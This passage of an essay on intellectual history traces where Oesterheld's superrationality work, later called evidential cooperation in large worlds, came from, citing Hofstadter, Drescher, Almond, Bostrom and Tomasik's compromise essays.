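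That section traces the idea to separate sources. Superrationality was Hofstadter's term, and philosophers had discussed the basic argument since at least 1977. Oesterheld's fullest source was *Good and Real* (2006) by Gary Drescher, who had already pointed out that this kind of cooperation doesn't require reciprocity. Oesterheld says the book strongly influenced his own chapter on superrationality. But Drescher applied the idea to people on Earth and didn't connect it with the other worlds he discussed elsewhere in the book.

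Others had made that connection in passing. In 2010 Paul Almond discussed how our decisions might correlate with those of other civilisations. In 2014 Nick Bostrom suggested that if we built AI that could cooperate with AIs elsewhere, other civilisations might be more likely to do the same. Oesterheld knew of no substantial treatment before his own.

The mechanism therefore came mainly from decision theory, and someone who had never read Tomasik could have used it. The earlier essays more plausibly supplied the purpose, which was to help groups with different values gain by compromising, along with much of the practical advice. The section Oesterheld added to the essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website fits this account, since it presents superrationality as one more reason for a rule Tomasik had defended since 2014. But the section cites the finished paper, so it shows only that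 the two lines of thought were compatible, not that one produced the other.

Researchers later renamed the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the subject lists work as recent as 2025, but the center says ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.
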